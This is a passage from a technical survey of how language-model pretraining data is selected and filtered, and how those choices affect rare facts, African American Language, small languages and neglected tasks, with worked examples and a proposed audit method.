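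*LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better. Because the larger collection had more text of every kind, the experiment shows that more examples of rare words help, but it does not show whether increasing their share of the training text would also help.

Real collections are less uniform than the invented biographies. Wikipedia, for example, contains both simple dates and difficult theories, and each may have its own threshold. Gu and colleagues therefore expect a model's average score on such a collection to change more smoothly, even if the model gains or loses individual facts abruptly. A developer who watches only the average could miss the loss of the rarest facts.

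### What small proxy models cannot detect

Because the threshold depends on model size, a test on a small model can give the wrong answer about a small domain. Gu and colleagues trained models of 410 million parameters with and without 1.28 million biographies. When biographies made up 10% or 20% of the training mix, the model learned no measurable facts from them, and its average on five common tests was 56.8%, compared with 57.4% without them. A developer using this model as a proxy for a larger one would conclude that the biographies only do harm, though a larger model could learn many of the facts from the same mix.

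The loss on biographies showed the same threshold, so replacing accuracy with loss does not solve the problem, even though loss changes more gradually. DoReMi used a 280-million-parameter proxy to choose data for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the measured power law holds over that range, a fact would have to be nearly 50 times as common for the proxy to learn it as for the large model to learn it.

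Proxies can still be useful for ranking mixtures by overall results. *Olmix* found that even models of 15 million parameters gave much the same ranking as a model of 1 billion. But a proxy could get this ranking right while missing everything that only the larger model can learn from a rare domain. Methods such as LinMix, which can give a domain zero weight based on small proxies, seem especially prone to this error.

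### Two ways to get facts over the threshold

Gu and colleagues tested two remedies that make each fact appear more often without increasing the whole collection's share of the training text. One is to discard some of the facts at random. The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter model, with biographies fixed at 20% of the training text.

| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
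| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to cover all 1.28 million people, so the last row is close to the maximum of 25%. Discarding 44% of the biographies raised the share of all facts the model learned from zero to about two fifths, while discarding slightly fewer had almost no effect.

This remedy would be uncomfortable for a collection about a small community, because it means training the model on no text about a large part of that community. Choosing at random at least avoids favouring the best-known members.

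The other remedy is to restate the facts briefly. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people and added short lines that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. They trained an existing model further on a mix in which this material always made up 10% of the text. Compared with using the original biographies alone, adding short lines equal to 10% of the biographies' length made each fact appear about twice as often, and the model learned 4 times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Scores on common tests stayed about the same.

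Short restatements could help a model learn about lichens or the history of a minority group, since rewording can preserve the facts. They would not help it learn African American Language (AAL), because the model needs to learn the wording itself.

### Removing whole sources

Some of the earliest large experiments on altered training data suggest that broad web text can replace much specialised text. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on The Pile, leaving out one category of sources at a time. They fine-tuned each model in the same way and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how each model's results differed from those of a model trained on all the sources.

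| Sources removed | Share of data removed | All questions | Academic questions | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −5.9% | −4.6% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2% | −1.5% | −5.8% |
| Academic sources | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% | −0.9% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +0.9% | +0.2% |

Removing medical papers clearly hurt answers to biomedical questions, but removing general web text hurt them nearly as much. Answers to academic questions got slightly better without the academic sources and much worse without the web text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover many academic topics. A subject that few people write about lacks that other coverage, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when its main source is removed.

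The smaller differences may be due to chance. Removing social sources, which supplied 1.2% of the data, lowered scores on web questions by 3.7% and raised scores on another set by 3.5%.

The same researchers filtered C4 at several strengths. A quality filter that kept 91% of the text raised the average score by 2.5%. A stricter one that kept 46% raised it by 0.7%, but lowered scores on questions about books by 6.7%. A toxicity filter that kept 61% of the text lowered the average score by 2.7%, though some of that drop may come from having less data.

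Models trained on heavily cleaned text also became worse at recognising toxic language. Models did best when the researchers had removed the least toxic pages from their training data. The tests covered hate speech and stereotypes, so a filter meant to protect minorities could make a model worse at detecting abuse aimed at them.

### Dialects and words for identities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested more directly whether attempts to remove toxic language harm a model's handling of minority groups. They applied four methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but only two of these involved training a language model on selected text:

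- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains GPT-2 further on comments that people have labelled non-toxic.
- GeDi trains a second, smaller model on non-toxic text and combines its predictions with GPT-2's.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal numbers while it writes.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic one.

The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets in AAL, on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all three sets, but more on AAL and on the tweets with identity words. PPLM raised it 2.1-fold on white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those with identity words. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL as on white-aligned English, and strong use of GeDi raised that ratio to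 almost 400.

These figures do not measure the effect of filtering a pretraining corpus. PPLM does not change the training data, and GeDi's ratio depends on how strongly the second model overrides the first. DAPT is the closest of the four to data selection, and its perplexity also rose disproportionately on AAL and identity words. However, it was the only method whose output human judges did not find less fluent than GPT-2's overall.

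Some of the damage from DAPT may come from training on online comments and testing on tweets, rather than from removing toxic comments, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the adapted model with plain GPT-2, not with a GPT-2 trained further on both toxic and non-toxic comments. They attribute the larger damage on minority text to the toxicity labels, because annotators unfamiliar with AAL often mistake it for abuse, and because much real abuse mentions minorities. Training on the remaining comments therefore teaches the model less about AAL and about text that mentions minorities.

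The comparison of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is closer to real pretraining because its models were trained from scratch. Training on the educationally filtered text raised perplexity more on African American tweets than on white ones. This is direct evidence that the choice of training text can widen a gap between dialects. But the filter also removed most informal writing, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing African American Language itself.

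### Few tests of groups in matched experiments

More recent experiments comparing filtered and unfiltered text seldom test dialects, cultures or rare facts. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens, chosen either by a filter or at random, and compared them on eight common tasks. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) trained Llama 2 further on filtered and unfiltered Romanian text. The filtered text gave better results on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Because these are translated American tests, they can measure whether a model reads Romanian but reveal little about what it has learned or lost about Romania.

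*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives reason to expect less harm from training large models on unusual text. In its smallest experiment, models with at least 330 million parameters did better with unfiltered text than with filtered text. But the researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and artificial text, so the result concerns mainstream writing. It suggests that a large model can learn from minority text without getting worse at the rest, but it doesn't show how much the model learns about the minority.

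Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang for *SLAyiNG*, one of the few experiments with a group's own language across many corpora. They tested 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 data mixes. With every mix, the models were worse at predicting slang from African American and Latine communities than slang with no specified ethnicity. Mixes with Common Crawl text generally gave better results than those with FineWeb. The mixes differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

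Veloso and colleagues also studied Dolma, one of these corpora, and found that the model trained on it predicted slang more easily in sentences with high quality scores. Toxicity scores were not significantly related to how easily it predicted the slang. They suspect that quality filters remove more of this slang than toxicity filters do, but their explanation contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. Sentences with high quality scores may also be closer to standard English, which would make them easier for any model to predict.

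The result was clearer when Veloso and colleagues added text. They trained an Olmo model further on 80% of their examples and tested it on the rest. Its average prediction error fell from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte of text, and it became less likely to prefer stereotypes about queer people. So a small amount of authentic text can improve how a model handles a group's language, at least when the test examples resemble the training examples and often use the same terms.

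### Scarcity and other causes

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less accurately about problems written in African American Language (AAL) than about the same problems in standard English. Splitting text into single characters instead of the usual tokens did not consistently narrow the gap in nine smaller models, which suggests that the gap comes from what the models learned in training. But the study compared existing models and did not vary how much AAL they were trained on, so it does not prove that scarce training text caused the gap.

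Yang also compared the gradients that the same problem would produce in AAL and in standard English. They differed more than the gradients of two unrelated texts in standard English. If this holds in ordinary pretraining, learning to solve a problem in one variety may help less with the other than the shared meaning of the two versions suggests, so standard English may not fully make up for missing AAL. The sources removed from The Pile had good substitutes elsewhere on the web, but a dialect may have fewer.

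Later stages of development can also create a gap. Yang found that the models used to score answers during later training sometimes penalised AAL. Stranisci and colleagues tested safety classifiers, which developers add to finished systems, and found that they treated mentions of some groups more harshly than others. A chatbot could therefore handle a subject badly even if its pretraining corpus covered that subject well.

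*DialectGen* (2025) found that words from several English dialects were scarce in two large training collections, and that image and video generators often failed on prompts containing them. Failures tended to be largest for the dialects with the least text, but no one had trained two otherwise identical generators on different amounts of dialect text, so it is unclear whether scarcity caused the failures.

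The materials for such an experiment on AAL already exist. Longpre and colleagues experimented with C4's block list when training their models, which they tested on question answering and toxicity. Deas and colleagues later showed that the list removes AAL disproportionately. To measure how much this loss of data affects a model's performance on AAL, researchers could train models with and without the list, keeping the amount of training equal, and test them on natural AAL.

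## Selection methods that protect small languages and neglected tasks

Gu and colleagues found that a model learns scarce facts only if they make up enough of its training text. Developers of multilingual models have long assumed something similar about languages, and many give small languages a larger share of the training text than they have in the available data. Newer methods apply the idea to target tasks by favouring text that helps with the task that has improved least so far.

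### Raising the share of small languages

The usual method raises each language's size to a power below 1 before calculating the shares:

share of a language = sizeᵃ ÷ sum of sizeᵃ over all languages

Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 units of text. Proportional sampling, with an exponent a of 1, gives them 90%, 9% and 1% of the mix. With a = 0.5, the sizes become their square roots (30, 9.5 and 3.2) and the shares become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The representation ratio is then about 7 for the smallest language and 0.78 for the largest.

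Researchers usually write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33 (exponents from 0.7 down to 0.3) for five well-known multilingual models.

The smallest language can fill its larger share only if its text is repeated. If the model in the example trains on 1,000 units of text in total, it trains on the smallest language's 10 units about seven times. Real gaps between languages are much wider. In mC4, a web corpus of about 100 languages, English has more than 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. With an exponent of 0.3, a model trained on a trillion tokens would train on the smallest languages' text over 100 times.

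A model that rereads text this often may overfit, memorising the text and getting worse at predicting new text in the same language. Chung and colleagues saw this with Yoruba. In runs of 250,000 steps, their largest model overfitted a lot and their smallest showed no clear overfitting, but in a longer run even the smallest began to overfit after about 300,000 steps. A developer who tests a sampling rule on a small model or in a short run could therefore miss the overfitting. But when Yoruba was left at its natural share of the data, its loss stayed far above that of English, and larger models alone hardly narrowed the gap.

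An alternative, UniMax, divides the training budget as evenly as possible but limits how often any text may repeat. It starts with the smallest language and assigns it an equal share of the budget. If using the full share would exceed the repeat limit, the language gets only as much as the limit allows, and the rest goes to the larger languages. The table applies this method to the three languages, with a budget of 1,000 units and a limit of four passes.

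| Language's size | Proportional | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | 70% | 57% | 60% |
| 90 | 9% | 22% | 28% | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 7% | 15% | 4% |

In this example, UniMax helps the middle language most. The smallest gets less than it would with either exponent, because UniMax limits how many times its text can be repeated. Chung and colleagues found that UniMax beat temperature sampling on TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in their own languages, and that its benefits lasted as models grew. A similar rule also did well when Held and colleagues compared 15 ways to weight sources.

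Upsampling also repeats mislabelled documents. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of mC4 in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi and half were in other languages. They therefore raised the language identifier's confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.95. This removed 6.1% of all documents but 86% of those labelled as Welsh, which gives Welsh a representation ratio of about 0.15. Some of the removed Welsh documents were presumably mislabelled, but others may have been real Welsh.

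### What other languages give up

Each language's share of the training data is part of a fixed total, so raising the share of smaller languages lowers the share of larger ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages, whose developers tried both temperature sampling and UniMax. Both methods improved results for the smaller languages but worsened them for English and Russian. The developers prioritized English and Russian, so they went back to proportional sampling.

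The same developers found that a model trained on English Wikipedia and text in three other languages predicted English less well than a model trained on the same English text alone. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (2025) attributes it to limited model capacity. Using 774 training experiments, it estimates how much larger a model and its training set must be to support more languages.

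*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by contrast, found no significant curse of multilinguality when the number of languages rose from 25 to 400 in models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. English and the other languages did not necessarily harm each other as long as each had enough tokens, but the smallest languages do not have enough. The models in the Wikipedia test had only 750 million parameters, so the two results may be compatible.

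The order of training data may also reduce the conflict between performance in English and in other languages. The Gamayun developers started with about 37% English text and later raised the share to about 70%. On English tests, their model caught up with one trained on over 70% English from the start, and it stayed ahead on multilingual tests.

### Filters that treat each language separately

A language can lose its text before sampling begins if developers apply a filter designed for another language. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, warn that earlier multilingual collections mostly used one fixed pipeline for every language. For their own collection, which covers more than 1,000 languages, they set the language identifier's threshold by a formula:

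threshold = median confidence − standard deviation, but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9

If the scores for a language have a median of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is 0.35, one standard deviation below the median. Models trained on Arabic or Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. For Swahili the best threshold was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. The threshold of 0.7 that mC4 used for every language would have removed more.

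Quality filters can also vary by language. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a classifier for each language on examples in that language. They kept the top 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish to leave enough text for training. They stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents per language drops quickly beyond the largest ones.

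Filtering only some languages would change the balance between languages. The developers of *Apertus* applied this filter to 20 languages and cut the rest by the same proportion. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that they kept the best 33% of documents in the filtered languages and a random 33% in the others. Each language therefore has a representation ratio of about 1 at this step.

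The October 2026 version keeps less text than the earlier one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continued training on the best 10% of documents in each of the 100 largest languages and a random 10% in the rest. A language with 50,000 pages would keep 5,000, though the earlier version of the model had already trained on other text. A random sample at least doesn't favour any style or subject. But discarding nine tenths of the text in a scarce language only to preserve proportions is the opposite of upsampling, and it leaves fewer distinct pages to repeat if the developers later want to raise that language's share.

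The filter behind the new version uses one classifier for all languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* tested an early form of it. The researchers pooled good examples from many languages and repeated those from small languages up to three times, so that large languages would not dominate. Models trained on the Spanish text this classifier selected averaged 38.6% on seven tests, compared with 37.5% for models trained on text selected by a Spanish-only classifier and 36.4% for models trained on unfiltered text. In French, text selected by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages led to higher average test scores than text selected by one trained on French.

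The good examples included questions from INCLUDE, a collection of regional exams that the researchers also used as a test. Some of the gain on that test is unsurprising because the filter selects pages that resemble it. The bad examples were random web pages, on the assumption that most contain boilerplate, noise or "informal prose". The filter may therefore learn to treat informal writing as poor in every language.

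Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, apply English standards to other languages more directly. They translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top 10% in each language, preserving the languages' natural shares. The filtering did not harm results on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. But the new classifiers applied the English criteria even to languages outside their training data. If they share FineWeb-Edu's preference for school subjects, a language could keep its share of the corpus but lose most of its writing on entertainment or everyday life.

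### Influence scores that favour some tasks

Selecting data by its effect on target tasks can also favour some tasks over others, because influence scores for different tasks may be on different scales. DIDS, for example, sums its scores over all tasks, so a task with generally larger scores counts for more. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, studied this problem in LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data. LESS estimates an example's influence on a task from the similarity of their gradients, and keeps the examples with the highest average influence on any one task.

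In one study, researchers used LESS to choose training data from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning exercises. They targeted seven tests, with the same number of validation examples from each. Influence scores were highest for MMLU, a set of academic exam questions, and LESS picked more examples for it than for any other test. Even so, this didn't improve results on MMLU. Llama-3-8B scored 64.7 on it when trained on the 10% of the data that LESS selected, and 64.9 when trained on a random 10%.

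Answer length may explain part of the bias. Across six of the seven tests, those with shorter answers had higher average influence (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU's answers are the shortest. A selection method could therefore choose more training data for a test with one-word answers than for one with long answers, whatever the model most needs to learn. However, length did not explain the differences between questions within a test, so there must be other causes too.

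The researchers' own method, BIDS, first puts the scores on a common scale. It does this separately for each validation example, because scores also vary within a task:

normalised influence = (influence − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are taken over all training examples' influence on that validation example. BIDS then selects training examples one at a time. For each candidate, it subtracts the average scores of the examples already chosen from the candidate's scores and finds the largest difference on any validation example. It adds the candidate for which this difference is largest.

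The invented table below has four candidates and two validation questions, one from an academic exam and one in a minority dialect.

| Candidate | Influence on exam question | Influence on dialect question | Normalised, exam | Normalised, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.02 | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| B | 6 | 0.01 | 0.39 | −0.93 |
| C | 4 | 0.03 | −0.39 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.06 | −1.16 | 1.39 |

A method that compares raw scores would pick A and B, which do little for the dialect question. BIDS picks D first because D has the highest normalised score, 1.39. It then picks A, whose score on the exam question is 2.32 higher than D's.

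The next table shows average scores on the seven tests after fine-tuning on the selected data.

| Model | Data selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

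BIDS had the best average in five of the six comparisons and tied with LESS in the other. It also beat three methods that do not use influence. When Dai and colleagues removed the step-by-step selection but kept the normalisation, Llama's average fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Removing the normalisation as well lowered it by another 0.1 to 0.7 points.

BIDS's lead over random selection is small and uneven. For Llama trained on 15% of the data, the lead comes entirely from IFEval, a test of following instructions, where BIDS scored 22.6 and random selection 18.8. On the other six tests, random selection was ahead by about 0.2 points on average. Four passes over the 15% that BIDS selected also beat one pass over the full data, 47.1 to 46.9, but only because of IFEval and, to a smaller extent, MMLU.

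BIDS did improve the model's score on its weakest test, which is what a neglected group would want. But the experiments cover only fine-tuning on reasoning exercises, and none of the seven tests concerns a dialect or a small community. Normalisation could also harm a group whose text is almost absent from the data. If no candidate helps with the group's questions, the differences between candidates' scores are mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes that noise look as important as real influence on other tasks.

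### Giving priority to the slowest-improving task

GRAPE adjusts domain weights during pretraining to help whichever target is improving most slowly. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, measure improvement relative to the current loss:

rate of improvement = (loss before a step − loss after it) ÷ loss before it

If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's from 2.0 to 1.9, the rates are 2.5% and 5%, so the first task gets priority. The method's objective is

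max over α, min over n: expected rate of improvement on task n

where α stands for the domain weights. It is another form of Group DRO, but the groups are target tasks, whereas in DoReMi they are sources of training text.

GRAPE keeps one set of weights for tasks and another for domains, and usually updates both every 100 steps:

new task weight ∝ old weight × e^(−c × alignment with the current training mix)

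new domain weight ∝ old weight × e^(d × alignment with the weighted tasks)

The alignment is the gradient for training text multiplied by the gradient for a task, with the task's gradient divided by the task's loss. It is high if training on the text would quickly lower that loss. The constants c and d control how fast the weights move. If the current mix does little for a task, that task gains weight, and then so do the domains that help with it. By contrast, DIDS gives less credit for a task once its loss stops falling.

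In this example, a developer trains on 80% English text and 20% text in a language related to a small language. The developer has one target task in English and one in the small language. Both constants are 1, and the tasks start with equal weight.

| Target | Alignment with related-language text | Alignment with English text | Alignment with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
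| English | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.92 |

The small language is improving more slowly, so its task weight rises from 50% to about 64%. With the new task weights, the alignment is 0.71 for the related-language text and 0.53 for the English text, so the related language's share of the mix rises from 20% to about 23%. With equal task weights, the alignments would have been 0.60 and 0.65, and the related language's share would have fallen to about 19%.

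Fan and colleagues tested GRAPE on web text divided into 20 topic clusters, with six reasoning tests as targets. They compared it with equal domain weights and with DoGE, which also uses gradient alignment but weights all tasks equally. The table shows accuracy for models with 0.7 billion parameters trained on 7.8 billion tokens.

| Test | Equal domain weights | DoGE | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 28.07 | 29.61 | 28.92 |
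| ARC-Easy | 52.99 | 57.58 | 55.60 |
| LogiQA | 28.57 | 25.96 | 28.58 |
| PIQA | 62.73 | 61.70 | 65.56 |
| SciQ | 84.00 | 86.40 | 84.50 |
| HellaSwag | 32.33 | 31.05 | 34.19 |
| Average | 48.11 | 48.72 | 49.56 |

GRAPE beat equal domain weights on five of six tests and effectively tied on LogiQA, where it was ahead by 0.01 points. DoGE gained more than GRAPE on the three science tests but scored below equal weights on the other three. GRAPE's lead over DoGE was larger in models of 125 million parameters, where it scored higher on all six tests and averaged 44.2 against 42.5. At that size, both methods scored below equal weights only on LogiQA, GRAPE by 0.3 points and DoGE by 2.6.

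### Eight languages outside the training mix

Fan and colleagues also used GRAPE to choose a mix of Wikipedia text in six languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian) for training models to predict text in eight others (Turkish, Danish, Catalan, Polish, Romanian, Portuguese, Dutch and Ukrainian). Models trained on GRAPE's mix predicted text in all eight better than models trained on DoGE's mix or an equal mix of the six.

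Two methods that fix the data weights before training helped some targets but harmed others. RegMix, which predicts good data mixes from many small training runs, slightly improved learning of Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish but worsened it for Dutch and Danish. CRISP, which weights each cluster of training text by how many target samples fall into it, helped only Turkish and harmed the other seven targets.

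The paper calls its eight target languages "low-resource", but Portuguese, Dutch and Polish have a great deal of text online. None of the eight was in the training mix. The experiment therefore shows how to choose among large languages to help related ones, but not how much weight a small language's own text should get.

The changes in the weights suggest that related languages help. When Ukrainian and Romanian had priority, GRAPE sampled more Russian and Italian text. Turkish, which has no close relative among the six sources, kept a high task weight while GRAPE shifted toward German and French. A high task weight shows that a language is behind, but it helps only to the extent that the available text teaches what the model lacks.

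### Whether these rules protect a group

A fairness constraint is a condition that a data selection must meet even if doing so lowers the average score. The fixed proportions in *Apertus* come close to being such a constraint for languages. BIDS and GRAPE favour the target that is furthest behind but do not set a minimum level for it to reach. Fan and colleagues prove that GRAPE's worst task loss approaches the lowest possible value, but their proof only covers losses with a simple bowl shape, and the losses of language models do not have that shape.

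Each of these methods also needs someone to name the group, so a method designed to protect minorities could reduce the share of one without its own label. Language upsampling requires a language label, and language identifiers at best label African American Language (AAL) as English. When developers move weight from English to smaller languages, AAL loses share along with the rest of English. In the three-language example, an exponent of 0.5 would give every dialect of the largest language a representation ratio of 0.78.

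BIDS and GRAPE could include AAL if developers gave them examples of it. GRAPE measures loss, so it needs only sample text, such as transcripts of natural speech, not questions and answers. It would still need domains that differ in how much they help with AAL, and Fan and colleagues found that the benefits were less distinct with seven broad sources than with 20 topic clusters. A group without sample text among the targets has no task weight, so it gains only if its text happens to help with a listed task.

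*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that tried to avoid lists of targets. The paper starts from a problem much like the one a minority faces. A model trained on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other reviews. When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and the rest was news unrelated to restaurants, the perplexity rose to 43.

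Topic CVaR automatically sorts sentences into ten topics by vocabulary, then trains mainly on the topics where the model does worst. A setting, α, caps each topic at 1/α times its natural weight. If three topics make up 10%, 10% and 80% of the text and α is 0.2, the two small topics can rise to 50% each when the model does worst on them. In practice, the researchers kept every topic at or above a tenth of its natural weight. The method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points without using the fact that the test would be on reviews.

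Two of their other experiments show how worst-case training can focus on text that is noisy or simply hard to predict. When they removed the topics and let the method pick the hardest sentences, perplexity rose above 80 because those sentences were often garbled. When they kept the topics but used raw loss, training focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews. They corrected this by subtracting the loss of a simple word-pair model trained on each topic, much as DoReMi subtracts a reference model's loss.

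GRAPE does not subtract such a baseline. If a target consists of text that no model can learn to predict better, such as serial numbers, its rate of improvement stays near zero and its task weight keeps rising. This takes priority away from tasks that could still improve, even though the target's gradients are little help in choosing domains. A developer who adds badly labelled text as a small group's sample could cause the same problem.

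Topic CVaR finds topics without anyone naming them, but a dialect spread over many topics would not get a topic of its own. The limit on weights is also too low for very small groups. The researchers never set α below 0.2 because small values made training unstable, and at 0.2, a topic that makes up 0.1% of the text can rise to at most 0.5%.

### Setting a minimum share

A developer could protect a group more directly by reserving part of the training text for it. No published method for selecting language-model training data appears to set a minimum share for a demographic group or to assign weights by group. Existing minimums serve technical purposes; DoReMi's, for example, keeps any source's weight from reaching zero.

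The closest methods either rewrite text or work with other kinds of data. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes FairBERTa, a model whose developers rewrote mentions of people in its training text to balance demographic groups. They kept the amount of text the same, and FairBERTa made fewer unwanted associations with these groups than an otherwise similar model. Rewriting changes who a text is about but does not add text written by members of those groups.

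Thudi and Maddison (2024) prove in *MixMax* that the right mixture of groups' data can be enough to protect the worst-served group. If a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, ordinary training on the mixture where even the best possible model does worst minimises the highest loss of any group. In tests on tabular data about people, the method raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.9% in relative terms when the groups' outcomes differed moderately. Thudi and Maddison tested the kind of network used in language models only on artificial sequences labelled by group, and a web crawl has no such labels for its authors.

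LinMix and similar methods predict a model's score by multiplying each domain's weight by its estimated value and adding the results. A developer could require one domain's weight to be at least 1%. If a model trained only on that domain is predicted to score 3 points lower than one trained only on the text it displaces, reserving 1% would lower the predicted score by 0.03 points. The prediction could be wrong, particularly if small proxy models cannot learn the domain's material, but the developer would have an explicit estimate of how much the minimum lowers the score.

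The amount of available text is a harder limit. A 1% share of a trillion-token training run is 10 billion tokens, which requires at least 2.5 billion distinct tokens if the model makes at most four passes over them. Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled 280,604 documents in C4 as African American Language. If these are of average length for C4, they contain about 120 million tokens, and four passes would fill only about 0.05% of the run.

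Even that estimate is too high, because many of the documents labelled as AAL contain none of it or only imitations. Developers would need to collect more of the community's own writing and speech before setting a minimum.

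## Audits and disclosure of training data

Developers need to know how much of a group's text they have and how much their pipeline removes before they can set a minimum share for that group. Shi and colleagues recommended ethical audits but did not describe one. Published studies of filters suggest how an audit could work, although none carries out every step on a single pipeline.

### The steps of an audit

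An auditor would draw a random sample of documents from before the first filter, because a later sample would miss documents that had already been removed. The auditor would label each document by topic, by whether a member of the minority group being studied seems to have written it, and by whether it is about that group. The sample has to be large, because if a dialect makes up 0.1% of the pool, 100,000 documents will include only about 100 in that dialect.

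The auditor would then run the sample through the developer's own pipeline in its usual order, marking the documents that each stage rejects instead of deleting them. This gives a retention rate for each group and topic at each stage. Lucy and colleagues tested filters one at a time, and they acknowledge that earlier processing can change a filter's results. To measure the effect of domain weights, the auditor would record how many times each document is used in training on average, since a document may be repeated.

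Each rate needs a confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved it. If a filter keeps 30 of 100 dialect documents, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method, runs from 22% to 40%. If it keeps 300 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 27% to 33%. Stranisci and colleagues used this method for their flag rates. The method treats every item as independent, but one website can supply many similar pages, so the true uncertainty is often larger. An auditor can allow for this by resampling whole websites. Significance tests also need a correction when an audit makes many comparisons. Testing 20 groups at seven stages takes 140 comparisons, and about seven of them would look significant at the 5% level even if every filter treated all groups equally.

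Next, members of the group would read a mix of kept and removed documents without knowing which were which. For each text, they could answer the questions that Stranisci and colleagues asked two students about the harm of keeping or removing it. The researchers want a more diverse group of annotators for future work.

Finally, the auditor would train models on the same number of tokens, changing only the step under examination, and test them on unseen text from the group. Finding no difference between two small models would not show that the filter is harmless to the group, because a larger model might learn rare material that small ones cannot.

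### How an imprecise classifier misleads an audit

In an invented example, an auditor samples 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are in African American Language (AAL). A classifier labels 1,500 documents as AAL, but only 600 of those are in AAL, so it misses 400 AAL documents. A filter keeps half of all documents.

The table shows two possible situations. In the first, the filter removes AAL more often than other text, but most of the mislabelled documents are encyclopedia articles about musicians, which it tends to keep. In the second, it removes AAL as often as other text, but most of the mislabelled documents are lists of search terms, which it tends to remove.

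| Documents labelled as AAL | Number | Kept in the first situation | Kept in the second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really AAL | 600 | 180 (30%) | 300 (50%) |
| Mislabelled | 900 | 540 (60%) | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,500 | 720 (48%) | 390 (26%) |
| Apparent representation ratio | | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| True representation ratio | | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An audit that relies on the classifier would miss a serious loss in the first situation and report one that did not occur in the second. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

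Checking documents by hand corrects much of the error. Suppose that, in the first situation, AAL speakers read 200 of the kept documents and 200 of the removed ones, and find AAL in 50 of the kept documents and 108 of the removed ones. Scaling up gives about 180 real AAL documents kept and 421 removed, a retention rate of 30%. The 95% interval is roughly 24% to 36%, well below the overall retention rate of 50%.

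This check doesn't cover the 400 documents that the classifier missed, and its results might not hold for them. Those documents are also hard to find, because only about one in 246 of the unlabelled documents is AAL. Speakers would have to read nearly 25,000 documents to find 100.

### Flag rates, benchmarks and communities

Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish the word lists behind their filters and report how often each list flags text about different identity groups. Other developers could then see a list's side effects before adopting it. The rates should cover all text about a group, not only sentences that some filter has already flagged.

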